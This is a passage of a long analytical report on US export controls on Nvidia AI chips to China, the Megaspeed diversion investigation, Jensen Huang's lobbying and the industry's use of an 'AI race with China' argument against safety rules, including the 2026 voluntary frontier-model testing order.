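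On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He said he had asked for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down. Lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids charging fees for export licence applications.

The payment is weak evidence of whether officials thought the sales were safe. Giving the Treasury 15% of the price doesn't make a chip that would help China's armed forces less dangerous, and an official who thought the chip harmless would have no reason not to ask for the money. But the payment gave the government a reason unrelated to the race to approve sales. It brought in very little, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

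### The B30A refused, the H200 approved

Nvidia also wanted to sell China the B30A, a cut-down chip from its newer Blackwell generation. Trump had said in August that he might allow a weakened Blackwell chip. After meeting President Xi in South Korea on 30 October, he said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick had advised against the sale. In early November the White House said it was not interested in selling Blackwell chips to China for the time being.

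The refusal is the best evidence from 2025 that the race limited what Trump would sell, because Nvidia badly wanted the sale and offering it might have won a concession from Xi. Lutnick's advice also gives some reason to doubt other officials' accusations a year later that he was protecting China's access to chips.

Five weeks later Trump approved the H200, which was older than Blackwell but far stronger than the H20, and raised the government's share to 25%. Bloomberg reported that officials had considered policies ranging from selling China nothing to flooding its market with Nvidia chips, and had judged Huawei's best system comparable to Nvidia's. The officials also estimated that Huawei could make a few million AI chips in 2026. In June 2025 Kessler, the Commerce under secretary, had told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

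On the analysis test, this is better than no analysis. Officials appear to have asked what the buyer could get elsewhere, which Commerce had refused to treat as important when it loosened supercomputer controls. But the White House did not publish the comparison or the estimate, so outsiders could not check them as GAO checked the Itanium forecast. The formal review came after the decision. Reuters reported that Commerce sent the H200 licence applications to the State, Energy and Defense Departments about ten days after Trump's announcement. By then the departments could influence the conditions of sale but were unlikely to tell the president that he had been wrong. We would expect convenient belief to produce an informal assessment by people who already favour selling, though a sincere strategist in a hurry might do the same.

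The Bureau of Industry and Security published the licensing rule in January 2026. Besides the 50% cap on Chinese shipments, the rule requires the exporter to certify that there is enough of the product in the United States, and that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take manufacturing capacity that American orders need. A laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before they go to China.

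The testing requirement helped with the legal problem by letting the government collect its share as a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. Nvidia's chips are made mostly in Taiwan, so chips that stop in the United States for testing pass through American customs. The day after the bureau announced the rule, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on chips of this kind that enter the country on their way elsewhere.

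The cap and the supply certification protect American buyers from shortages, but neither depends on what Chinese developers could do with the chips. If American customers bought a million H200s, Nvidia could sell China 500,000, however much those chips would help Chinese developers. Officials concerned mainly with the lead over China would more naturally have set a ceiling on the computing power China could buy. The limits actually chosen suit a government that wants to sell and has to answer a complaint from Congress about supply to American buyers.

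### Nvidia's campaign

Nvidia had little presence in Washington before 2025. It reported spending about $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and several million dollars in 2025, still far less than Meta, which spends more than $20 million a year. Huang's access to Trump mattered more than the money. The two met repeatedly in 2025, and *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Huang largely won Trump and Lutnick over to his argument for keeping China dependent on American chips.

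Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, described Nvidia and Huang as "key drivers" of the argument for selling chips as a strategy. Trump and Lutnick repeat that argument, so a listener who already discounts Huang's opinion should not treat theirs as independent support for it.

Nvidia's main fight in Congress was over the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Nvidia said the act addressed a nonexistent problem, because the company never left American customers short to supply others. White House officials also opposed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips, supported it, so there were commercial interests on both sides.

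On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and then Republican senators. Four days later congressional negotiators released a final defence bill without the GAIN AI Act, and the day after that Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. The January rule gave American buyers some of the protection that the act would have given them, but the administration could change the rule without asking Congress.

A year later, Huang's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), listed among his principles that America should get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country. This seems to conflict with fighting a bill that would have given American buyers priority, but it may not, since Nvidia objected that it already served them first, and a company can share a bill's aim but dislike its paperwork. Still, by the consistency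 test, Huang accepts the race premise mostly in forms that don't restrict his sales.

He also testified that America "must win the global AI competition" and is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He had been making the same case in public and to Trump for more than a year. His willingness to repeat it to Congress is some evidence that the argument isn't just cover, though opinions about strategy are hard to prove false. He would be about equally likely to give this testimony whether the argument was a sincere strategy or a convenient belief.

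Other bills are still pending. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales. On 4 December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described the Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment, as still to come.

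### What came just before each decision

The table lists the main decisions with what had recently happened between Huang and Trump and between the United States and China.

| Date | Decision | Who decided | Huang and Trump | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | The administration, through Commerce | Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club days before | Tariffs rising on both sides |
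| 14 July 2025 | H20 licences promised | The administration; Lutnick and Bessent defended it | Met on 10 July | A truce in June that covered rare earths |
| August 2025 | 15% share of revenue | Trump | Met on 6 August | Tariff truce about to expire |
| Early November 2025 | B30A refused | Trump, with Rubio, Greer and Lutnick against the sale | Huang had lobbied for Blackwell sales | Xi summit on 30 October |
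| 8 December 2025 | H200 approved with a 25% payment | Trump | Met on 3 December | Five weeks after the summit |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing | Bureau of Industry and Security, following Trump's decision | No separate change of policy | Truce continuing |
| 16 November 2026 | Controls on overseas data centres | Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule | Huang had resigned days before | Xi meeting due on 19 November |

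In July, August and December 2025, Huang got what he wanted within days of meeting Trump, but he had also been in contact with Trump before the decisions that went against him. On 9 April 2025, NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to control the H20 after the Florida dinner. The government notified Nvidia of the control that same day.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the failed requests matter. Suppose a meeting comes just before 90% of favourable decisions if lobbying drives policy. If lobbying does not drive policy, suppose the figure is still 60%, because Huang sees Trump so often. The three favourable decisions would then raise the probability that lobbying drives policy from 0.5 to 0.77. Now suppose 30% of requests fail if lobbying drives policy and 50% fail if it does not. The H20 ban and the B30A refusal would then lower the probability to 0.55.

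The timing test is as weak here as in the encryption case. Trump's and Xi's governments were negotiating almost continuously, so every decision in the table falls near a truce, a deadline or a summit. Bessent's and Lutnick's July 2025 statements about rare earths are stronger evidence than all the dates.

### Megaspeed

A government can also help a rival by not enforcing its own export controls. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for ways to check where exported chips were. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented out their computing power, became the main test of that promise. Officials suspected it of passing chips on to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

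Commerce investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 American officials asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June they inspected Megaspeed's premises with the Singapore authorities, as the Commerce and Justice Departments later disclosed (CNA, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month.

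Accounts differ on what happened next in the investigation. *The New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said he had Kessler's permission. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the report that the investigation then stalled. The case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Nobody has announced charges.

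The sequence looks bad for Commerce, but the transfer to Justice could explain it, since investigators often stop work on a case that prosecutors want to take over. If Justice asked for the case before Nvidia's lawyer called, the call may have made no difference. If Justice asked much later, Commerce had left the case idle for months. It is unclear from public accounts when Justice asked.

Other officials wanted Commerce to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a step that does not require a criminal case. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick to act since autumn 2025. In May 2026 Lutnick received an intelligence memo about Megaspeed that Rubio had overseen. When officials raised the company in meetings of deputies, Kessler said the decision was Lutnick's.

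On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, senior officials met in the White House Situation Room. According to unnamed sources, Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the list, and Lutnick said he would look into it. Commerce's spokesperson said the two men had no such conversation.

Bessent has since confirmed the disagreement, though not the scene. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports a television interview in which he said that the Treasury, Defense and State Departments and the trade representative had for months favoured listing Megaspeed, "but Commerce has the pen". This is puzzling, because the committee that manages the list can add a company by majority vote, and State and Defense are permanent members. But Commerce chairs the committee and issues the rules that change the list. Bessent did not say whether the members had ever voted.

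Caputo and Curi's six sources say that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November 2026, but that no action followed any of the approvals. By their account, officials went from the Situation Room to the Oval Office on 5 November, where Lutnick warned that the measures would start a trade war with China. Trump called Elon Musk, who sided with the other officials, and Trump then told them to go ahead. Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick proposed drawing up options. One official said that Lutnick had previously seen Trump in private to change his mind.

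These sources mostly belong to the side that wanted action, and it suited them to blame Lutnick rather than the president. Still, Trump could have settled the argument by insisting on action after May if he had been determined, and he did not seem to mind that the offices were divided. Asked about the dispute on 16 November, he said that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a "blowup", and added, "They both are acceptable but they are different views."

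### Why Commerce stopped adding companies

Megaspeed's case fit a wider pattern. Curi and Caputo found that, as of 11 November 2026, the Commerce Department had not added any companies to the Entity List in more than a year. Reuters had reported that the government was holding off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 firms that officials considered security risks.

The pause coincided with the trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in the autumn of 2025. Under that truce, the United States also suspended for a year a new rule that extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed ones, and China suspended its October controls on rare earths. So the pause looks like part of a bargain, and Lutnick's reported warning about a trade war is the reason we would expect someone protecting that bargain to give.

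Lobbying explains the pause less well. Listing Megaspeed would have embarrassed Nvidia and drawn attention to its other customers in the region, but Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. It also had no obvious interest in most of the other firms that Commerce left off the list, so the pause probably had a broader motive than helping one chipmaker. In Megaspeed's case, Commerce may have had both motives.

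The analysis test gives an unusual result here. Commerce had investigated, inspected and received an intelligence memo, so officials had the assessment that their stated concern required, but they did not act on it. Their inaction is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that compute decides the race, unless Lutnick thought the evidence against Megaspeed was weak or expected the harm from Chinese retaliation to outweigh the value of the chips. He has not made either argument publicly in any detail.

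The missing listing also gave Nvidia a defence. Commerce can restrict sales to a particular buyer without a listing by sending the seller an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it must apply for a licence. Nvidia says there was no such letter about Megaspeed. Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, points out that if officials had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 and never formally told Nvidia to stop, Huang's position is easier to defend and Lutnick's is harder.

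### November 2026

Early in November, news organisations reported that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The suspicion is unproven, and Huang denies giving her confidential information. The reports made a slow dispute between departments public. Huang resigned on 12 November.

Four days later the administration announced new controls on overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

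- Exporters need a licence to ship covered chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, unless an American company runs the data centre.
- Overseas data centres that supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China have 90 days to get a US licence, or they may face export restrictions later.
- Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt from the licence requirement.

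The 90-day provision addresses a gap in the older controls, which covered chip shipments but did not stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips in Malaysia. The government cannot easily license a foreign data centre's sales, but the operator will want more American chips, so officials can threaten to block its next order. The exemption could be large, because Alibaba runs online shops, ByteDance and Tencent run social media services, and all three are among China's leading AI developers. Its size will depend largely on how Commerce distinguishes a system that serves a shopping site from one that trains models.

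In the same rule, the administration formally withdrew the Biden rule on global chip exports. Commerce had said in 2025 that it would not enforce that rule and would replace it. The replacement took about a year and a half, and in that time billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Commerce might have had good reasons to dislike the Biden rule, but it does poorly on the analysis test because it removed a control on indirect sales to China without deciding what would replace it.

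The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release. Departments seldom disown their own regulations. The announcement is the clearest evidence in this case that the government was divided, because it came from the department that lost the dispute.

By the timing test, the rule was not a response to new information about China. Officials had known about Megaspeed since 2024, and Chinese companies had openly rented chips in Southeast Asia for years, so only the publicity was new in November. AsiaOne notes that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings with China, and he was due to see Xi in Shenzhen three days later. The rule could therefore also have been a bargaining move, although its 90-day deadline and place in the regulations make it harder to trade away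 than a threat.

Nvidia's sales stopped at almost the same time. On 17 November Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping them. Its forecast included no further sales of these chips, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If the 25% charge applied to the whole amount, the government collected about $600 million. The halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement between Washington and Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

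The data centre rule did not forbid these sales, which went directly to licensed Chinese buyers. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Bessent said in an interview after the trip to Asia that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access had been curtailed. He saw no need for more limits on older chips. So Bessent, who had fought Lutnick over Megaspeed, still accepted the H200 policy. The two disagreed about smuggling, rented compute and how far to risk angering China, but neither proposed ending the licensed sales.

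Nvidia's chair had said that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). On 22 November, however, Trump wrote that Huang's return would be the best thing for the company and the country (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The next day Nvidia announced that the board had reinstated him unanimously after input from senior levels of the government satisfied it that he posed no national security risk. Nvidia also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance.

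Huang later disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board. Trump was helping to choose the head of a company whose compliance his own government was investigating, though he could have believed that Nvidia needed its founder to beat China. Within one week, he had approved a rule that Nvidia's Chinese customers would dislike and campaigned for Huang, who had argued for selling to them.

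### The hearings in December

Before November, Huang had denied that there was evidence of Nvidia chips being diverted to China. On 1 December he answered questions from House committees in private for 11 hours. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had agreed under oath that some chips had been diverted. Two days later Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee the same thing, but maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

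Huang's earlier denial does poorly on the audience test, because he answered differently under oath. But new reporting came out between the two answers, so he may have learned something. Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres, and Huang told the senators that knowing the final user was a real problem because "they're not my customers".

The amount of smuggling is uncertain. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, partly because China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Some of that gap doesn't indicate smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. The category also includes ordinary servers, but the analysts infer that many are AI servers because shipments through Indonesia and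 Malaysia had average prices of $350,000 to $450,000. Those prices are good evidence that expensive machines took this route, but weaker evidence of how many were restricted or smuggled.

Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, opened the hearing by saying that the race with China "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk. Katie Britt, a Republican, called his support for selling older chips to China "totally unacceptable". A White House spokesman replied that the administration had been "very consistent" in reserving the most advanced chips for American companies. That is true of the B30A decision but does not address the H200.

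The committee has asked Lutnick to testify on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not come. Scott has also ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter it has issued since January 2025. Meeks wants to know why the administration did not vet the H200 applications more carefully. If Commerce hands over the records, they may show whether anyone compared the value of the truce with the value of the chips, and whether Lutnick gave the same reasons inside the government as he did on television.

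## The race argument against AI safety rules

While Huang told Washington that selling chips to China would help America win, other technology executives used the same race to argue against rules on their own products. They began years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He said that if the United States restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* contrasts this warning with his jog around Tiananmen Square two years earlier, when he was courting the Chinese government. This is only slight evidence of insincerity, since a company can want to enter China's market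 and also fear Chinese rivals.

### Company campaigns

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September but gave a different reason, that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an article critical of the industry, the bill's opponents also relied on ordinary economic arguments, and appeals to national security work best on federal politicians.

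Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, says that policymakers who favour regulating AI start saying "we need to beat the Chinese" when he brings up China. This gives lobbyists a reason to use the argument whether or not they believe it. Andreessen may well believe it, since he has also published an essay calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

Meta has put more than $85 million into the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation" in its advertisements. In 2025 the group ran Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

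In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan. The submission mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including those for faster data centre construction, more use of AI in government and looser copyright limits on training data. Kaufmann counted worst-case claims on many unrelated questions among the signs of exaggeration, and OpenAI's submission comes close to that. The company had also used the argument in private. According to *The New Yorker*, chief executive Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". This conclusion is more damaging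 than the usual suspicion because Altman was making a factual claim to people whose job was to check such things.

In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give to candidates directly. Leading the Future has raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own that focus on state politics.

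Other companies used the race to ask for more government support. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. After Trump's inauguration, Wang told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war". Companies have also used the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules, according to the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race*.

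### A history of the argument

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the industry came to rely on the race argument. Liu's article in Transformer, which draws on the paper, starts in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It follows the argument through advertisements, industry papers, congressional hearings and government appointments, and records who used it and what they wanted.

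The researchers found that the industry had used the same race argument to support quite different policies. Under Biden, officials who thought AGI might come soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first used the race to justify chip controls. Under Trump, officials who doubted that AGI was near used it to justify selling chips abroad and removing rules at home. Krishnan, the White House adviser who measured success by market share, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the race showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI.

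A history like this can show who made the race argument and what they asked for when they made it. It is much weaker evidence of how far the argument changed what legislators did, because companies usually made economic arguments at the same time. Liu leaves the advocates' motives open and allows that some are "true believers" while others want contracts, lighter rules or returns on their investments.

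Liu also argues that American speakers have misread China. The Chinese government's main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, is mostly about spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI, and it has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. One analyst told Liu that betting on sheer computing power would make little sense for Chinese companies that are short of chips and capital. If that is why China is not racing, selling it chips could make it more likely to race.

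Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this and adds that the approval of H200 chip sales to China suggests the US government has not consistently raced either, though China may feel compelled to race if the story spreads. A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* said the US uses the race as an after-the-fact "rationalization of policy". These judgements concern whether the argument is true and whether it drives decisions, but an official who is mistaken about the race can still be sincere.

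Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist and has close links with Anthropic. The article is hard on opponents of AI safety rules, as a reader might expect given this funding. But Liu also criticises two research organisations that the foundation funded, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for helping to shape Biden's thinking about the race, and the funding is a less likely explanation for that criticism.

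### What each company stood to gain

Anthropic makes the race argument forcefully but reaches the opposite conclusion to Nvidia's about chips. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he proposed that a group of allied countries build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Anthropic has also favoured government testing of AI models, and in 2026 it withheld its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from wide release.

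The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) calls Anthropic's position incoherent because the company wants international rules that would need China's cooperation, while also wanting to deny China chips and accusing it of stealing American models' abilities. The objection has some diplomatic force, because it is hard to negotiate with a government while trying to hold its industry back. But the two positions are strategically consistent. Chip controls lengthen a country's lead and safety rules use some of it up, so a country that withholds chips from its rival can spend a month on testing with less risk of losing its lead.

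Anthropic's position on testing, like its position on chips, suits its business. A testing requirement would burden Anthropic less than it would burden a company that does no testing.

Meta published its most advanced models openly, and users removed the safety restrictions from one release within days. A rule that made developers responsible for misuse would have hurt Meta more than companies that keep their models on their own servers. Nvidia gains from anything that keeps its customers building AI, whether in California or Shenzhen. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many young companies, and compliance costs take up a larger portion of a young company's budget.

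OpenAI has taken several positions on AI regulation. In March 2025 it asked Congress for relief from 781 proposed state AI bills. That December, as *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Bateman, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) pointed out, it proposed its own California law on companion chatbots. The Justice Department could in principle have sued to block that law under Trump's order. By May 2026 OpenAI supported voluntary government testing, while Brockman's super PAC was campaigning against tighter rules.

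Senators from both parties have invoked a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two of them at a Senate hearing in May 2025, where the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Senators who agreed on the need to win would soon disagree about what that required.

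### Preempting the states

In 2025 Cruz led an effort to preempt state AI laws, that is, to override them with federal law, by putting a ban on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. The effort failed after last-minute hesitation from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was certain to lose.

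The White House tried again in the autumn, pressing Congress to include preemption of state AI laws in the annual defence bill. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* reports that Congress refused despite intense pressure from Trump and the industry. Trump then signed an executive order, which did not need Congress's approval.

At the signing on 11 December, Trump said that not acting would be "the greatest gift to China" and that China has "one vote", meaning Xi's. Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control*, an AI-assisted summary of the transcript, contains both quotations. Sacks said that state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and had passed more than 100. According to Bloomberg Government, Treasury Secretary Bessent told reporters that the contest was "pass/fail versus China".

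Cruz compared the order with Clinton's light-touch approach to the internet in the 1990s and credited that approach with much of America's later growth. The comparison leaves out the Clinton administration's limits on exports of strong encryption in the same years.

Later in the same session Trump said that under another president the country "would have had a big rare earth problem", and that he and Xi now talked about AI "quite a bit". He was publicly crediting his good relations with Xi for the supply of minerals on the same day he signed an order to beat China. He did not link the minerals to the H200 sale he had approved three days earlier, but the remark fits the bargaining reading of that sale better than anything in the order does.

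Sacks had argued that conflicting state rules would make it hard to build and sell new models, and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, one of Bateman's co-authors, thought this worry was the order's basic motive. Bateman thought the order aimed to outcompete China and to reduce Democratic states' influence over the industry. He doubted that it was urgent, because few state laws overreach and Colorado had already delayed the one law that Trump named. The big AI companies said surprisingly little about the order. Scott Singer, another co-author, explained that California's main law on advanced AI was a compromise the industry had accepted, and that lawsuits over it would create new uncertainty.

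The order does poorly on the analysis test. In the text the White House published, Trump gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. He would not have needed to ask if the administration had already worked out which laws slowed American companies.

### The testing order of May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model changed the argument inside the White House by raising the prospect of AI-assisted attacks on banks, hospitals and power grids. In the spring of 2026 officials drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, publicly suggested that the government might license AI models the way it approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

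The draft, as described in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), was much milder than a licensing system. Most of it told federal agencies to strengthen their own computer systems. The disputed part let a developer ask whether its new model counted as a "covered frontier model", a category that the National Security Agency would define by classified tests of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 90 days before release, so that officials and selected companies could find and fix weaknesses. Taking part was voluntary, and the drafters added that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing.

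The White House invited company leaders to a signing on Thursday 21 May, but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said that the United States was leading China and everyone else, and that he did not want to do anything to get in the way of that lead.

Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called Trump that morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed" the order, one official said. He had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Elon Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night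 and Thursday morning. Meta and Musk's company xAI did not immediately respond to Axios's requests for comment. The accounts of these calls come from unnamed people, and what Musk and Zuckerberg said is less clear than what Sacks said.

One of Axios's sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". Officials were also fighting over which agencies would be in charge. Commerce wanted to keep its lead in testing models, the intelligence agencies wanted that role, and some in the industry asked why the Treasury should run a clearinghouse for software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favoured the voluntary scheme, so the companies with the most advanced models were not the ones that stopped it.

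### The case for delay

Someone could sincerely oppose the order, and Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported it, set out much of the case against it. A company that took part might release its model up to three months after a competitor that refused, so the scheme would penalise cooperation. Either few companies would join, or officials would want to make joining compulsory, to be fair.

Commerce's testing centre might also have been overwhelmed. Companies had recently released six major models in three months. At that pace, the government would have had up to six models under review at once if each review took the full 90 days, and about two with a 30-day window. The centre may not have had enough staff for either workload.

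Sacks's main worry was that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice. Once the government has reviewed some models, a bank or hospital may refuse to buy one it has not reviewed, and a company that declines review may look reckless. The clause against licensing did not bind administrations after Trump's, and Sacks also feared that one of them could easily make the scheme compulsory because the procedures and staff would already exist.

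Officials would also have helped choose which companies got early access to new models. Those companies could have fixed their software first, while excluded competitors would have faced the same attackers unprepared. Because the tests were classified, an excluded company would have struggled to show that the choice was unfair. Some in the industry also wondered whether a developer sharing a model with the US government for 90 days could share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

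Finally, a sincere opponent could think the security gain was small. Leading developers already submitted models voluntarily to Commerce's centre, so the order would have added coordination and classified expertise to existing testing.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order was worth its drawbacks. They argued that cancelling it did not keep the government out of model releases, because officials were already intervening informally, without settled rules. Kahn reports that the White House had blocked Anthropic from letting more companies use Mythos but scrutinized OpenAI's GPT-5.5 less, though it was almost as capable. Under a fixed procedure, the White House might have treated the two companies alike. Frazier and Rozenshtein also expected that a serious AI-assisted attack would lead to hurried and much harsher rules.

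Their reply is a strong response to the claim that cancelling the order protected companies from the government. It is less effective against the concern about delay, since a company could dislike both the informal interference and the 90-day delay.

### The June version

Trump signed an order with the same title on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The text was nearly identical to the leaked draft (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, identifies two notable differences. Trump cut the government's access from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, and he added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who had to be consulted.

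In the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days run before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners, and the clause against mandatory licensing remains. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks won the shorter window and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory.

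The changes help to show which objections mattered. Shortening the window from 90 days to 30 addresses the complaint about delay and eases the staffing problem. It doesn't make it any harder for a future president to make the scheme compulsory. Sacks may have decided that this risk was tolerable, or accepted the best terms he could get. Adding the Commerce Department settled part of a quarrel between departments and had nothing to do with China. Trump had not mentioned that quarrel when he spoke of protecting the lead.

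### September 2026

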